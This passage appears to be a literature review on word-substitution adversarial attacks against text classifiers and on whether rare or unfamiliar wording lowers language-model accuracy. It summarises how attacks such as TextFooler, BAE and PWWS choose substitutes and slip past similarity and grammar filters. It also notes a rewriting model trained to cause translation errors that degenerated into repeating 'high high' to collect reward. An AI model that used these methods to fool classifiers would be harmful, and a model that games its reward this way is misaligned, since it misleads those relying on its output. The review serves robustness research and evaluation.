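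The table of word vectors holds one vector per word, so "strong" has the same neighbours in a film review as in an article about weightlifting. A thesaurus separates the senses of a word, but programs often merge them. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the review sentence "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a large lexical database, lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense of "recommend". It lists "urge" and "advocate" under another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. A program that merges the two lists may well produce "I highly urge it".

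Chiang and Lee examined the substitutions made by PWWS, an attack that takes its replacement words from WordNet. PWWS had swapped 26,600 words in 4,140 altered news items. Only about 20% of the new words were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% matched a different sense of the original word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as "recommend" for "recommends", which usually break the grammar.

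Word vectors and masked models did worse on the same test. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in the vector table included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and BERT's top 30 guesses for a hidden word included an average of 0.08. More than 27 of the 30 had no listed relation to the original word. The test is strict, because a word can fit a sentence without being a WordNet synonym, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the unlisted words. The share of usable candidates is probably higher than these figures suggest, but it would have to be many times higher for most candidates to be good.

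### Why the filters let odd words through

The filters in step 3 are meant to catch bad candidates, and Chiang and Lee tested three common filters. A threshold on word-vector similarity removes antonyms and random words quite well, but it barely separates synonyms of the word's intended sense from synonyms of its other senses. It even lets through wrong forms of the original word more easily than true synonyms, because the wrong forms have vectors closer to the original's.

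Sentence similarity scores also do little to catch bad substitutions. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item with random common words, and the similarity to the original stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower, so some of this text could pass. Replacing words with antonyms gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with synonyms.

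The third filter was LanguageTool, a grammar checker. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. An attack that combines a strict similarity threshold with LanguageTool therefore tends to produce wrong verb forms, because they score well on similarity and LanguageTool misses most of them.

### Why searching for failures makes the text odder

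The program keeps only the swaps that hurt the classifier, and this selection can make the text odder than the list of candidates would suggest. Suppose 27 of the 30 candidates for a word are odd and three are natural. An odd candidate changes the classifier's answer 10% of the time, and a natural one 2% of the time. The list then contains, on average, 2.7 odd words that work and 0.06 natural words that work, so about 98% of the successful swaps are odd, compared with 90% of the candidates. More generally, if a share q of the candidates is odd, the share of odd words among successful swaps is

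q·f_odd / [q·f_odd + (1 − q)·f_nat],

where f_odd and f_nat are the success rates of odd and natural words. This is larger than q whenever odd words fool the classifier more often.

Small faults also add up. In Chiang and Lee's data, TextFooler changed about nine of the 39 words in an average news item. If readers accept each swap with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, they will accept all nine only 39% of the time.

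*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) measures how text quality falls as an attack gets stronger. Its four criteria for an altered text are whether it fools the classifier, stays similar to the original, reads fluently, and keeps the same correct label. Changing one word can make a sentence hard to read or change its correct label. Altering a few pixels rarely makes an image unrecognizable or changes what it shows, so the last two criteria need little attention for images.

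Xu and colleagues tuned six attacks to lower the accuracy of sentiment classifiers to set levels, roughly 90%, 80% and 70% on Yelp reviews. They measured fluency with a length-adjusted log probability under XLNet, counting only the texts that fooled the classifier. When HotFlip lowered one classifier's accuracy from 96.6% to 93.2%, 82.8% and 70.6%, the altered reviews scored 3.5, 7.0 and 9.8 lower on fluency than the originals. TextFooler reduced fluency less, by 1.6 at an accuracy of 85.8% and 2.8 at 70.8%. Three cruder attacks, which alter the word vectors directly and then look up the nearest real words, often produced incoherent strings of words.

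People who rated a sample of the reviews mostly agreed with these scores, except that they found TextFooler's reviews at the strongest setting slightly more natural than unaltered ones. The sample had only 50 reviews for each attack and setting, and TextFooler could change at most seven words per review, so this result is weak evidence about heavier editing.

### How readers judge the edited text

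The most extensive survey of readers is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which covered 378 people and more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. The texts came from three datasets of film and business reviews. Nine attacks produced the altered texts, all of which had changed the answer of a small classifier. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same review. They labelled each text as positive or negative and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

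Participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original and recognised 60.3% as computer-altered. They also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts and judged 21.4% of them to be computer-altered, so the edits account for about 17 points of the mislabelling rate and 39 points of the detection rate. The wrong labels matter a great deal for accuracy because these reviews have only two possible labels and an attack starts from an item the classifier gets right. When readers chose the other label for an altered text, they agreed with the classifier that the attack had supposedly fooled.

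| Attack | Source of new words | Readers gave the original label (%) | Readers suspected alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered texts) | | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| FGA | Word vectors | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| IGA | Word vectors | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | Word vectors | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| PSO | Words sharing units of meaning | 63.5 | 68.5 |
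| BERTAttack | Masked model | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| CLARE | Masked model | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| BAE | Masked model | 55.4 | 50.6 |

BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than most of the other attacks, but readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. This is to be expected from masked-model infilling, because the model selects words that fit the gap, and "terrible" fits "The cast is ___" as well as "strong" does. A test set can therefore pass a fluency check and still have many wrong labels. The attacks that used word vectors nearly always kept the label but often produced suspicious text. FGA's low suspicion figure may be partly due to a 20% limit on the share of words it could change, although IGA had the same limit and raised more suspicion.

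Participants who suspected a text could also mark the words they thought the computer had changed. They correctly marked 45% of the changed words, and 52% in a later part where they knew how many to look for. Unclear meaning seems to have been an important clue. On a scale from 1 to 4, unaltered texts scored 3.44 for clarity and altered ones 2.60. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts that they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest.

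The grammar results are harder to interpret. When participants saw an altered text beside its original, they reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of cases, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues report errors in 38.9% of texts seen alone. They also report that participants were less suspicious of texts with errors (44.6%) than of texts without them (73.0%), and saw fewer errors in texts with more altered words. They conclude that grammar does not explain suspicion.

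A simpler explanation is that the analysis reversed the grammar answers for texts seen alone. The questionnaire asked whether the text "respects" grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, then participants were actually more suspicious of ungrammatical texts and found more errors in heavily edited ones. A reversal would also explain why BERTAttack appears to have the fewest errors when readers see its texts alone and the most when they also see the originals, and why CLARE shows the opposite pattern. The 40.6% comes from a differently worded question and does not have this problem.

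As more words were changed, participants became more suspicious and found the meaning less clear, but they did not choose the wrong label more often. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to sample evenly from edits of every size up to 40% of the words, but about 27% of the judgements in the first part concerned texts with 35% to 40% of their words changed. The overall figure of 60.3% is therefore based on quite heavily edited text.

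### Degrees of suspicion

When people can only answer yes or no, a faint doubt counts as much as certainty. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, instead asked people to rate sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, a much smaller gap than the earlier survey might suggest. The two attacks based on word vectors, one of them TextFooler, scored 2.23 and 2.24, and their differences from unaltered text fell just short of statistical significance.

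If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the unaltered ones. If anything above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues point out that the 71% is closer to the 60.3% from Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the resemblance is misleading because readers also suspected so many unaltered sentences. The difference between altered and unaltered text is only 10 points by either standard, compared with 39 in the earlier survey. Longer texts with more changed words may explain part of this gap between the surveys. Readers also found the task hard, since all three raters gave the same score to only 43 of the 315 sentences that had three ratings.

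BAE's sentences were the most suspicious, at 2.68, although BAE had done better than TextFooler in the earlier survey. Tonni and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. Sentences with typing errors came next, at 2.55. The program that added the errors could damage up to half of the words in a sentence, far more than most people would. That may be why these sentences seemed more suspicious than TextFooler's, even though people often make typing errors and seldom write "usa childish comedies" for "american teen comedies", as TextFooler did. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that edits to program code lowered naturalness ratings by 14% on average, and that typing errors did the most harm.

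The suspicion scores had almost no correlation with automatic measures of how similar an altered sentence was to its original (the strongest correlation was −0.14). A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that altered text looks natural.

### Are people better at swapping words?

Some of the oddness might come from poor programs, and some from having to change single words while leaving the rest of the sentence alone. Morris and colleagues found in 2020 that attacks succeed much less often under stricter filters, which raised the question of whether good substitutions exist at all. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 people try the task on 170 film reviews. Participants could replace words but not add or delete any, and were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact.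 After each attempt, they saw how the classifier's prediction had changed.

The human participants fooled the classifier with 49% of the reviews, compared with 99% for TextFooler and 100% for SememePSO, another attack. Other people judged that only 58% of the successful human edits kept the original sentiment, against 82% to 93% for the four attacks, so people under pressure to fool a classifier also ended up changing the meaning.

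Among edits that fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment, human edits lowered naturalness by 0.50 on a five-point scale. TextFooler's edits lowered it by 0.67, BAE's by 0.20 and SememePSO's by 0.17, while Genetic's raised it by 0.16. None of the four programs differed significantly from people, but the estimates are rough because only about 50 human edits met both conditions. The results are compatible with a moderate advantage for either people or TextFooler. Among edits that failed to fool the classifier, human edits lowered naturalness significantly less than BAE's but did not differ significantly from Genetic's.

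One review, which began "it boggles the mind", shows why the task is hard. A participant changed "boggles" to "amazes", a common word with nearly the right meaning, but the change spoils a fixed phrase. Raters gave the human version 4.3 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original and 1.5 for Genetic's version, which changed "ever seen" to "always observed".

Naturalness also fell as the share of changed words rose, with a correlation of −0.31. The successful edits changed about 4% to 8% of the words on average, and the reviews were often long. That probably explains much of the contrast with Dyrmishi and colleagues' results, since their readers saw short texts with far heavier changes.

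A follow-up paper, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), analysed the words the participants had chosen. Both people and programs replaced words with rarer ones, but the programs' substitutes were much rarer. People's substitutes were typically 1.8 times rarer than the words they replaced (a gap of 0.6 in the natural logarithm of word frequency), while the programs' were about 4 to 12 times rarer (gaps of 1.5 to 2.5). People's substitutes were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except Genetic.

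The two studies suggest that word-by-word substitution makes some oddness hard to avoid, even for a careful native speaker. The rare vocabulary, however, comes largely from the programs. Readers did not clearly penalise it, so naturalness ratings can miss a difference in word frequency that may matter to a classifier. An evaluator who wants to rule out unfamiliar wording should measure both naturalness and word frequency.

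People seem to produce more fluent text when they can rewrite a whole sentence. In *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025), human rewrites scored 4.9 for fluency, while those of three automatic methods scored 3.8 to 4.3. The rewrites were meant to change the sentiment, so they are not perturbations, but the scores suggest that perturbed text is unnatural partly because the changes are restricted to single words.

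### Rewriting by language models

Language models avoid that restriction, and their rewrites look much more natural than the output of the older attacks, though not always as natural as the originals. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rewrite English texts to make them harder to translate. They also trained a second version of the model, rewarding rewrites that a translation program handled badly. The reward included terms for grammar, length and similarity to the original, but none for naturalness as such.

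Ten people then rated the naturalness of 50 of the original texts and both rewrites of each from 1 to 100. The table also shows scores from a language model, which rated a larger set of the same kind from 0 to 100.

| Text | Grammar, rated by people | Naturalness, rated by people | Naturalness, rated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 67.1 | 82.0 |
| Plain rewrite | 74.8 | 64.4 | 91.8 |
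| Rewrite trained to cause errors | 67.1 | 60.0 | 87.2 |

People found the plain rewrites more grammatical than the originals but slightly less natural. The Llama model used as a judge rated both kinds of rewrite as more natural than the originals, the reverse of the human order. The same model had produced the plain rewrites, so its ratings may be biased toward its own style. Evaluators who use a model to check naturalness should at least choose a different model from the one that wrote the text.

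The 2.7-point loss for plain rewrites may not apply to ordinary paraphrases. The instructions invited idioms, wordplay and unusual phrasing, and the raters were native German speakers with advanced English, who may react differently to such phrases than native English speakers would.

Training the model to cause errors lowered naturalness by a further 4.4 points, and more training made the text far worse. Zogaj and colleagues stopped at step 2,000. By step 3,500, the most common pair of words in the rewrites was "high high", which occurred 1,965 times, compared with 29 for the most common pair in the original texts. The model had found wording that reliably earned a reward and repeated it everywhere. As with word-substitution attacks, a program was searching for failures, and the quality checks were too weak to keep the text normal.

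Choosing among finished paraphrases may harm naturalness less. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), three doctoral students rated the naturalness of paraphrased summaries of research papers. Their ratings did not differ significantly between ordinary paraphrases and ones selected to shift a model's review score. Three raters could easily miss a small difference, but the damage was clearly much milder than "high high".

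Raters also disagree about what sounds natural. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that most disagreements over model-written paraphrases were about naturalness rather than meaning, and that agreement was low for synonym swaps in particular. Two of the three annotators were not native speakers of English. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives its raters clearer instructions. Native speakers answer separate questions about meaning and naturalness, and reject a sentence as unnatural only if a native reader who didn't know a machine wrote it would notice something wrong. This is fairer than telling raters to look for computer-altered text, which invites them to suspect every sentence.

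Even if every rewrite passes this test, the rewrites as a set can differ from the original benchmark. Model-written text often has lower perplexity, and the instructions to the rewriter can also change the style. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* prompted the model to complete any sentence fragment naturally. This would turn a benchmark full of clipped questions such as "capital of France" into one made up of complete sentences, even though each sentence is good English.

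## Does unfamiliar wording lower accuracy by itself?

Unfamiliar wording distorts a perturbation test only if it lowers the model's accuracy. Researchers have tested whether it does by trying to change how familiar a text is without changing its meaning. Their results disagree, largely because other things changed too.

### Prompts with low perplexity

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that a prompt works better when its perplexity is lower, because a model follows familiar instructions more easily. They wrote 4 to 13 prompts by hand for each task, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back, which produced roughly 100 to 180 prompts per task. They then filled each prompt with 1,000 examples and compared its average perplexity with the model's accuracy.

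The models were Bloom and three sizes of OPT, all from 2022 and far weaker than current ones. On AG News, a news topic classification task, the largest OPT model scored 40.9% with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts for this task, accuracy tended to be lower when perplexity was higher. The correlation was −0.77, so perplexity accounted for about 59% of the variance in accuracy.

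AG News fit the hypothesis unusually well. Gonen and colleagues report 28 such correlations, for seven classification tasks and four models. Of these, 23 were negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16 of those were statistically significant. But the median correlation was only −0.20, which corresponds to 4% of the variance. On IMDB film reviews, the smallest OPT model did significantly better with higher-perplexity prompts.

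Some of the correlation also comes from features other than familiarity. In a word-translation task, prompts that put quotation marks around the word had lower perplexity and worked better. The quotation marks may help by showing which word to translate. Among prompts with quotation marks, the correlations for the largest OPT model were between −0.28 and −0.38, compared with −0.44 or stronger across all prompts.

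For perturbation tests, a bigger limitation is that all the prompts were reasonable English. The five with the highest perplexity for a grammar task were questions such as "Is this example correct English?", all with perplexities close to 25. The study therefore compares fluent instructions with slightly more predictable ones, and doesn't show what happens when a program puts "brawny" into a film review.

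Gonen and colleagues also used perplexity to choose prompts. The three lowest-perplexity prompts for each task beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. Most of the gain came from one news task, Newspop, where both models improved by about 10 points. Without Newspop, the average gains were about 0.3 and 1.0. On AG News, choosing prompts by perplexity lowered Bloom's accuracy by 12.5 points.

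*The language of prompting* (2023) contradicts the hypothesis more directly. It compared prompts with the same meaning but different grammar or synonyms, and neither perplexity nor word frequency generally explained which ones worked best. This conflicts only partly with the median correlation of −0.20, which also leaves nearly all the variation unexplained.

### Rewriting prompts to lower their perplexity

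A correlation between existing prompts doesn't show that making a prompt more familiar would improve it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, tried to lower perplexity deliberately. Their method writes a paraphrase one token at a time and picks the token x with the highest value of

α ln P_target(x) + (1 − α) ln P_para(x).

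P_para is the probability from a model told to paraphrase the original prompt. P_target is the probability from the model that will do the task, which is given only the paraphrase so far. A higher α favours wording that the task model assigns a high probability, and a lower α favours faithfulness to the original. The main experiments set α to 0.5 and used the same model for both probabilities.

The paraphrases raised accuracy by an average of 2.64 points for Mistral-7B and 1.85 points for Starling-7B across the seven tasks Gonen and colleagues had used. Mistral's gains were fairly even, with improvements on six of the tasks. Starling's average is misleading because its accuracy rose by 14.4 points on the grammar task but fell by an average of 0.2 points on the other six.

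AG News, which had supported the hypothesis most strongly in the earlier study, was an exception here. Starling's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.4% even though the paraphrases lowered perplexity from 12.1 to 8.5. Mistral's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.2% with the low-perplexity paraphrases, but it also rose to 71.6% with ordinary paraphrases that more than doubled the perplexity. Liu and colleagues suggest that AG News needs more precise instructions because it has four labels. This explanation is not very convincing because Newspop, also a news-sorting task, had one of the strongest correlations in the expected direction.

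The correlations are weak evidence either way. They seem to rest on five averages per task, one for each way of producing prompts. With five points, a correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Of the 14 correlations, one clearly meets that threshold and another is borderline.

Liu and colleagues also tested low-perplexity paraphrasing on instructions that programs had damaged with typing errors or word substitutions. It improved the accuracy of Alpaca, a small open model, by up to 10.13%. This is closer to a perturbation test, but the paraphrase both repairs the instruction and makes its wording more familiar, and the repair alone would make the instruction easier to follow.

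One of their examples also shows why low perplexity can't be enough. The original instruction asked whether an excerpt was positive or negative. With the highest weight on familiarity, the method produced "Determine the remainder when 101 is divided by 10," which had the lowest perplexity in the example (4.53) but was unrelated to the task.

### Rare and common wordings of the same problem

Perturbation tests usually edit the question and not the instructions around it. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, took school mathematics problems from GSM8K and compared a version in rare words with a version in common ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rewordings of each kind for every problem. Lu and colleagues then chose the rewordings with the lowest and highest frequency, using the geometric mean of the word frequencies:

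F(x) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K),

where f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of the K words in the text. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared the two versions with the original. A problem stayed in the set only if all three were sure that the meanings matched, which left 738 of the 1,319 problems. Lu and colleagues also built a similar set of 575 commonsense questions.

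| Model | Mathematics, rare words (%) | Mathematics, common words (%) | Commonsense, rare words (%) | Commonsense, common words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55 | 71.54 | 70.43 | 72.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70 | 68.70 | 67.47 | 69.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49 | 88.75 | 75.30 | 77.04 |

The gap of about 8 points in mathematics is as large as many of the accuracy drops that evaluators attribute to missing invariance. If rare wording alone caused it, a word-substitution test could produce a large drop without changing the feature it was meant to test. The commonsense gaps are much smaller, at only 10 to 13 questions.

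Rarity alone may not have caused the mathematics gap, because the instructions to GPT-4o-mini changed complexity along with frequency. They called for "less common, more complex words" in one version and "more common, simpler words" in the other. The rare versions of the mathematics problems averaged a reading grade of 6.35 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses word and sentence length, while the common versions averaged 4.36. The rare versions also had somewhat more deeply nested grammar. Both versions had nearly the same number of words, so length in words doesn't explain the gap.

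Lu and colleagues argue that complexity is separate from frequency because the two correlate only weakly. But a weak correlation across items doesn't remove the difference in complexity between the sets, which is two school grades. Their translation experiment provides better evidence. In 144 pairs whose grammar was equally deeply nested, common wording still raised the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 16.04 to 20.82. They report no such comparison for mathematics, and equal nesting doesn't make the words equally simple or clear.

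The translation result has a separate problem because the reference translates the original sentence, so even a perfect translation of the rare version may match it less well. In one example, the rare version replaced "songs" with "musical selections", and a faithful translation of that phrase will lose points against a reference that uses the word for "songs". Another example changed "child abuse or trauma" to "child exploitation or mental harm", which has a slightly different meaning. If such a loose paraphrase was accepted, some of the rare mathematics problems may also be vaguer than the originals.

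The accuracies also look low. Models of this kind usually solve about nine in ten GSM8K problems, but DeepSeek-V3 solved only 71.54% of the easier versions. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on common wording was 67.1% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 68.6% for the one with 72 billion, although a model ten times larger would normally do clearly better. Something other than mathematical ability seems to have limited the scores, such as the prompt, the length allowed for answers or the program that extracted them.

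That problem would make the true gap look smaller if it affected both versions equally, but it could create the gap if it affected the rare versions more. Suppose the model really solves 95% of the problems in either wording, but the scorer misses 33.1% of the correct answers to rare versions and 24.7% of those to common ones. The measured accuracies would then be 63.55% and 71.54%, the same as DeepSeek-V3's. I found no direct evidence that this happened, but checking the failed answers would show whether it did.

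Whenever a model solved a problem in rare words, it also solved it in common words. With common words, DeepSeek-V3 solved 59 problems it had missed with rare words, and lost none. This strongly suggests a systematic difference between the two sets, but the lack of any reversals is surprising, because random variation would normally produce at least a few. It is also hard to tell how much rarer the rare wording was, because the published frequency statistics list 526 pairs for mathematics and 738 for translation, the reverse of the sizes given elsewhere in the paper.

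Lu and colleagues support their results with a mathematical argument that rare wording raises surprisal. In simplified form, it splits the average surprisal of a text into three parts:

average surprisal = −ln F(x) + δ + η.

The first part is the rarity of the words. δ is the model's average error in estimating how common each word is, and η is the change due to context, which is negative when the context makes the words easier to predict. If δ and η are small enough, the text with rarer words must have higher surprisal. This is reasonable, but it concerns how predictable the question is, and a model can assign low probability to every word of a problem and still add up the numbers correctly.

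### Rare words in minimal pairs

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, measured surprisal and accuracy separately. They rebuilt BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs, with words from three frequency bands. Each band covers all 67 of BLiMP's grammatical contrasts, with 1,000 pairs per contrast. Common words had a Zipf frequency of 3.5 to 5.5, rare words 2.4 to 3.2, and very rare words 1.2 to 2.2. A typical common word was more than 100 times as frequent as a typical very rare one. The model was correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

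The grammatical sentences became much less probable as their words became rarer, but accuracy hardly changed. Between the most and least frequent words, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less probable on average if the logarithms are natural. In the seven base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points from common to very rare words. Their average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.0%, a loss of about 6% of their advantage over the 50% expected from guessing.

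The result depends on both sentences in a pair being equally rare. The effect of the rare words then cancels out of the comparison, as the probability of the message does in Hu and colleagues' account of minimal pairs. Suppose a pair with common words has log probabilities of −40 for the grammatical sentence and −43 for the ungrammatical one. If rare words lower both by 20, to −60 and −63, the grammatical sentence still scores higher by 3. If only the grammatical sentence had rare words, the comparison would be −60 against −43, and the ungrammatical sentence would score higher no matter how well the model had learned the grammar.

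The effects cancel exactly only if rare words lower both sentences' probabilities by the same amount. Some contrasts use different words in the two sentences, such as one verb that can take an object and one that can't. White and Arase draw both words from the same frequency band, so the reductions should be similar but not identical. Across all the contrasts, the average difference in log probability between the two sentences fell only from 2.70 to 2.62.

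The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the answer options. A rare word in one of the options can change the answer simply by making that option less probable. Rare words in the question have no such direct effect, because the scorer only counts the probability of each option given the question. Evaluators who swap words in both places should report results for questions and options separately.

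### When the model has to know the word

The average loss is small, but accuracy drops a lot on some contrasts. The table gives the average accuracy of six base models with common words, then the change in points with very rare words. The last two columns come from a second test, in which White and Arase asked the model whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

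| Contrast | Comparing sentences: common words (%) | Change | Asking the model: common words (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb can be passive | 79.9 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −15.1 |
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" can refer to | 65.3 | −9.9 | 90.5 | −17.9 |
| Whether a verb can do without its object | 66.6 | −1.6 | 87.0 | −14.4 |
| Gender of "himself" or "herself" | 97.4 | −7.5 | 97.9 | −8.5 |
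| Verb agreement with a distracting noun nearby | 65.5 | +9.1 | 82.3 | +5.0 |

The large losses occur where the task depends on information about a particular word. Choosing between "were lugged" and "were lolled" requires knowing that "lug" can take an object and "loll" can't. Judging a sentence in which "a bhikkhuni edifies herself" is easier with the knowledge that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun. A model trained on few examples of these words may lack that information, even if it handles passives and pronouns well.

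Subject-verb agreement requires much less knowledge of the word, because the ending usually shows whether a noun is singular or plural. Rare words even helped in some of these cases, because they don't form familiar phrases. A phrase such as "most sergeants have" sounds right by itself and can mislead the model when the real subject is the singular noun "lieutenant" earlier in the sentence.

White and Arase also checked whether very rare words lowered accuracy because models split them into more tokens. When they compared only pairs with similar token counts, the average loss grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, so token count doesn't explain it. Only about a third of the pairs remained in this comparison, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

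Unusual word combinations also had a small effect. In the sentences, 17.7% of combinations with common words, such as a verb with its object, never appeared in a large collection of American English, compared with 86.3% of combinations with very rare words. Within the same contrast and frequency band, the quarter of sentences with the least familiar combinations scored 75.8%, and the quarter with the most familiar scored 78.0%.

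Human ratings give the clearest evidence that unnatural text doesn't always cause errors. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 contrasts and rated the naturalness of the grammatical sentences from 1 to 5. In eight contrasts where the models' accuracy had declined, naturalness fell from 3.28 with common words to 2.27 with very rare ones, and accuracy on the sampled pairs fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. In three contrasts where accuracy had been stable, naturalness was even lower, at 2.15 with common words and 2.00 with very rare ones, but accuracy was 90.4% and 92.8%. The models handled very unnatural sentences well when recognizing the grammar didn't require knowing the words.

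The human answers also suggest that some of the models' losses were reasonable. In the eight declining contrasts, people who made a choice picked the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. "Can't decide" responses were about twice as frequent with the very rare words, and more than half of them cited unknown words. When White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two people had chosen the intended answer, the models' loss shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Ambiguous or incomprehensible items explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it. These results can't be used to estimate a typical loss, because White and Arase chose the eight contrasts for their declining accuracy.

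The figure of 0.6 to 2.6 points also depends on how the model gives its answer. When White and Arase asked the models for a judgement instead of comparing the probabilities of two sentences, the losses were 1.6 to 4.5 points in the base models, excluding one small model that was close to guessing, and 1.2 to 4.5 points in three instruction-tuned models. These figures are probably a better guide to benchmark questions, which also ask the model for an answer.

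This makes the 8-point gap in the mathematics study easier to understand, if the gap is real. A word problem may depend on several rare words, and misreading one of them can make the answer wrong. If a problem has ten such words and the model has an independent 1% chance of misreading each, it will lose nearly 10% of the problems it would otherwise solve. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9% of the problems that it solved when they were written in common words. The calculation only shows that a small difficulty with individual words could add up to a gap of this size. Still, failing to understand "relinquished" in a problem about marbles is a more plausible cause than the text's high overall surprisal.

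In perturbation tests, therefore, both a word's frequency and its role matter. Replacing "film" with "photoplay" in a review should do little harm if other words in the sentence express the verdict. Replacing "funny" with an equally rare word of praise could do much more, because the classifier needs to have learned the new word to give the right answer. Such a failure does in a sense show that the classifier lacks an invariance, but to rare words rather than to synonyms in general.

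### Lower perplexity and worse results

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that edits that make a text more predictable can still lower accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar text is not the main cause of accuracy drops. The study tested systems that search a collection of documents and give the best matches to a language model, which answers the question. GPT-4o reworded the questions by making them more formal, adding redundant information or making them ambiguous. A separate program added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words.

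Under GPT-2 Large, the reworded questions had lower average perplexity than the originals, and the questions with typing errors had higher perplexity. For questions that people had typed into Google, the table shows recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the first five results. BGE is a neural search model, and BM25 is an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question.

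| Version of the question | Average perplexity | BGE recall (%) | BM25 recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 64.59 | 35.87 |
| More formal | Lower | 61.65 | 32.80 |
| Redundant information | Lower | 55.10 | 23.64 |
| Ambiguous | Lower | 51.60 | 23.55 |
| Typing errors, 10% of words | Higher | 50.04 | 25.87 |
| Typing errors, 25% of words | Higher | 34.35 | 17.12 |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that the losses do not come from how natural the questions are to a language model. This conclusion goes too far for two of the three rewordings. They told GPT-4o to make the ambiguous version unclear to answer, so it may no longer have the same right answer. The redundant version is much longer. For example, one eight-word question about the Cannes film festival became a long sentence about filmmakers, actors and a picturesque city in France. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity whether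 or not they are more natural, as Wang and colleagues found with Wikipedia articles.

The formal version is a fairer test because it changes the style but little of the content. Recall fell by 1.2 to 7.3 points in all 12 combinations of three question sets and four search methods. The average loss was about 2.3 points for the two neural methods and 4.5 for the two versions of BM25. BM25 contains no language model, so the perplexity of a question can't affect it. Its recall probably fell because GPT-4o had replaced words that also appeared in the relevant documents. The same mismatch may affect neural search models to a lesser degree.

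The formal questions were not necessarily more natural, either. The original "when does the cannes film festival take place" has no capital letters or question mark, like many search queries. GPT-4o changed it to "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" The new wording may be more predictable to GPT-2 because it resembles edited prose, but it is less like the text search systems usually receive.

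Typing errors raised perplexity and did the most damage to BGE, but a misspelling also removes a word that the system needs to search for, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Typing errors also lowered the language models' accuracy considerably when they had to answer from memory. When Perçin and colleagues gave them the correct documents, the models mostly recovered from errors in 10% of the words, although the questions were just as strange. A strange question seems to do less harm when the surrounding text makes up for the damaged words.

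### Larger and newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The newest model in any of them is Google's open Gemma 4, and the mathematics study used models from 2024. The 8-point gap and the much smaller losses in FreqBLiMP may therefore not hold for current systems.

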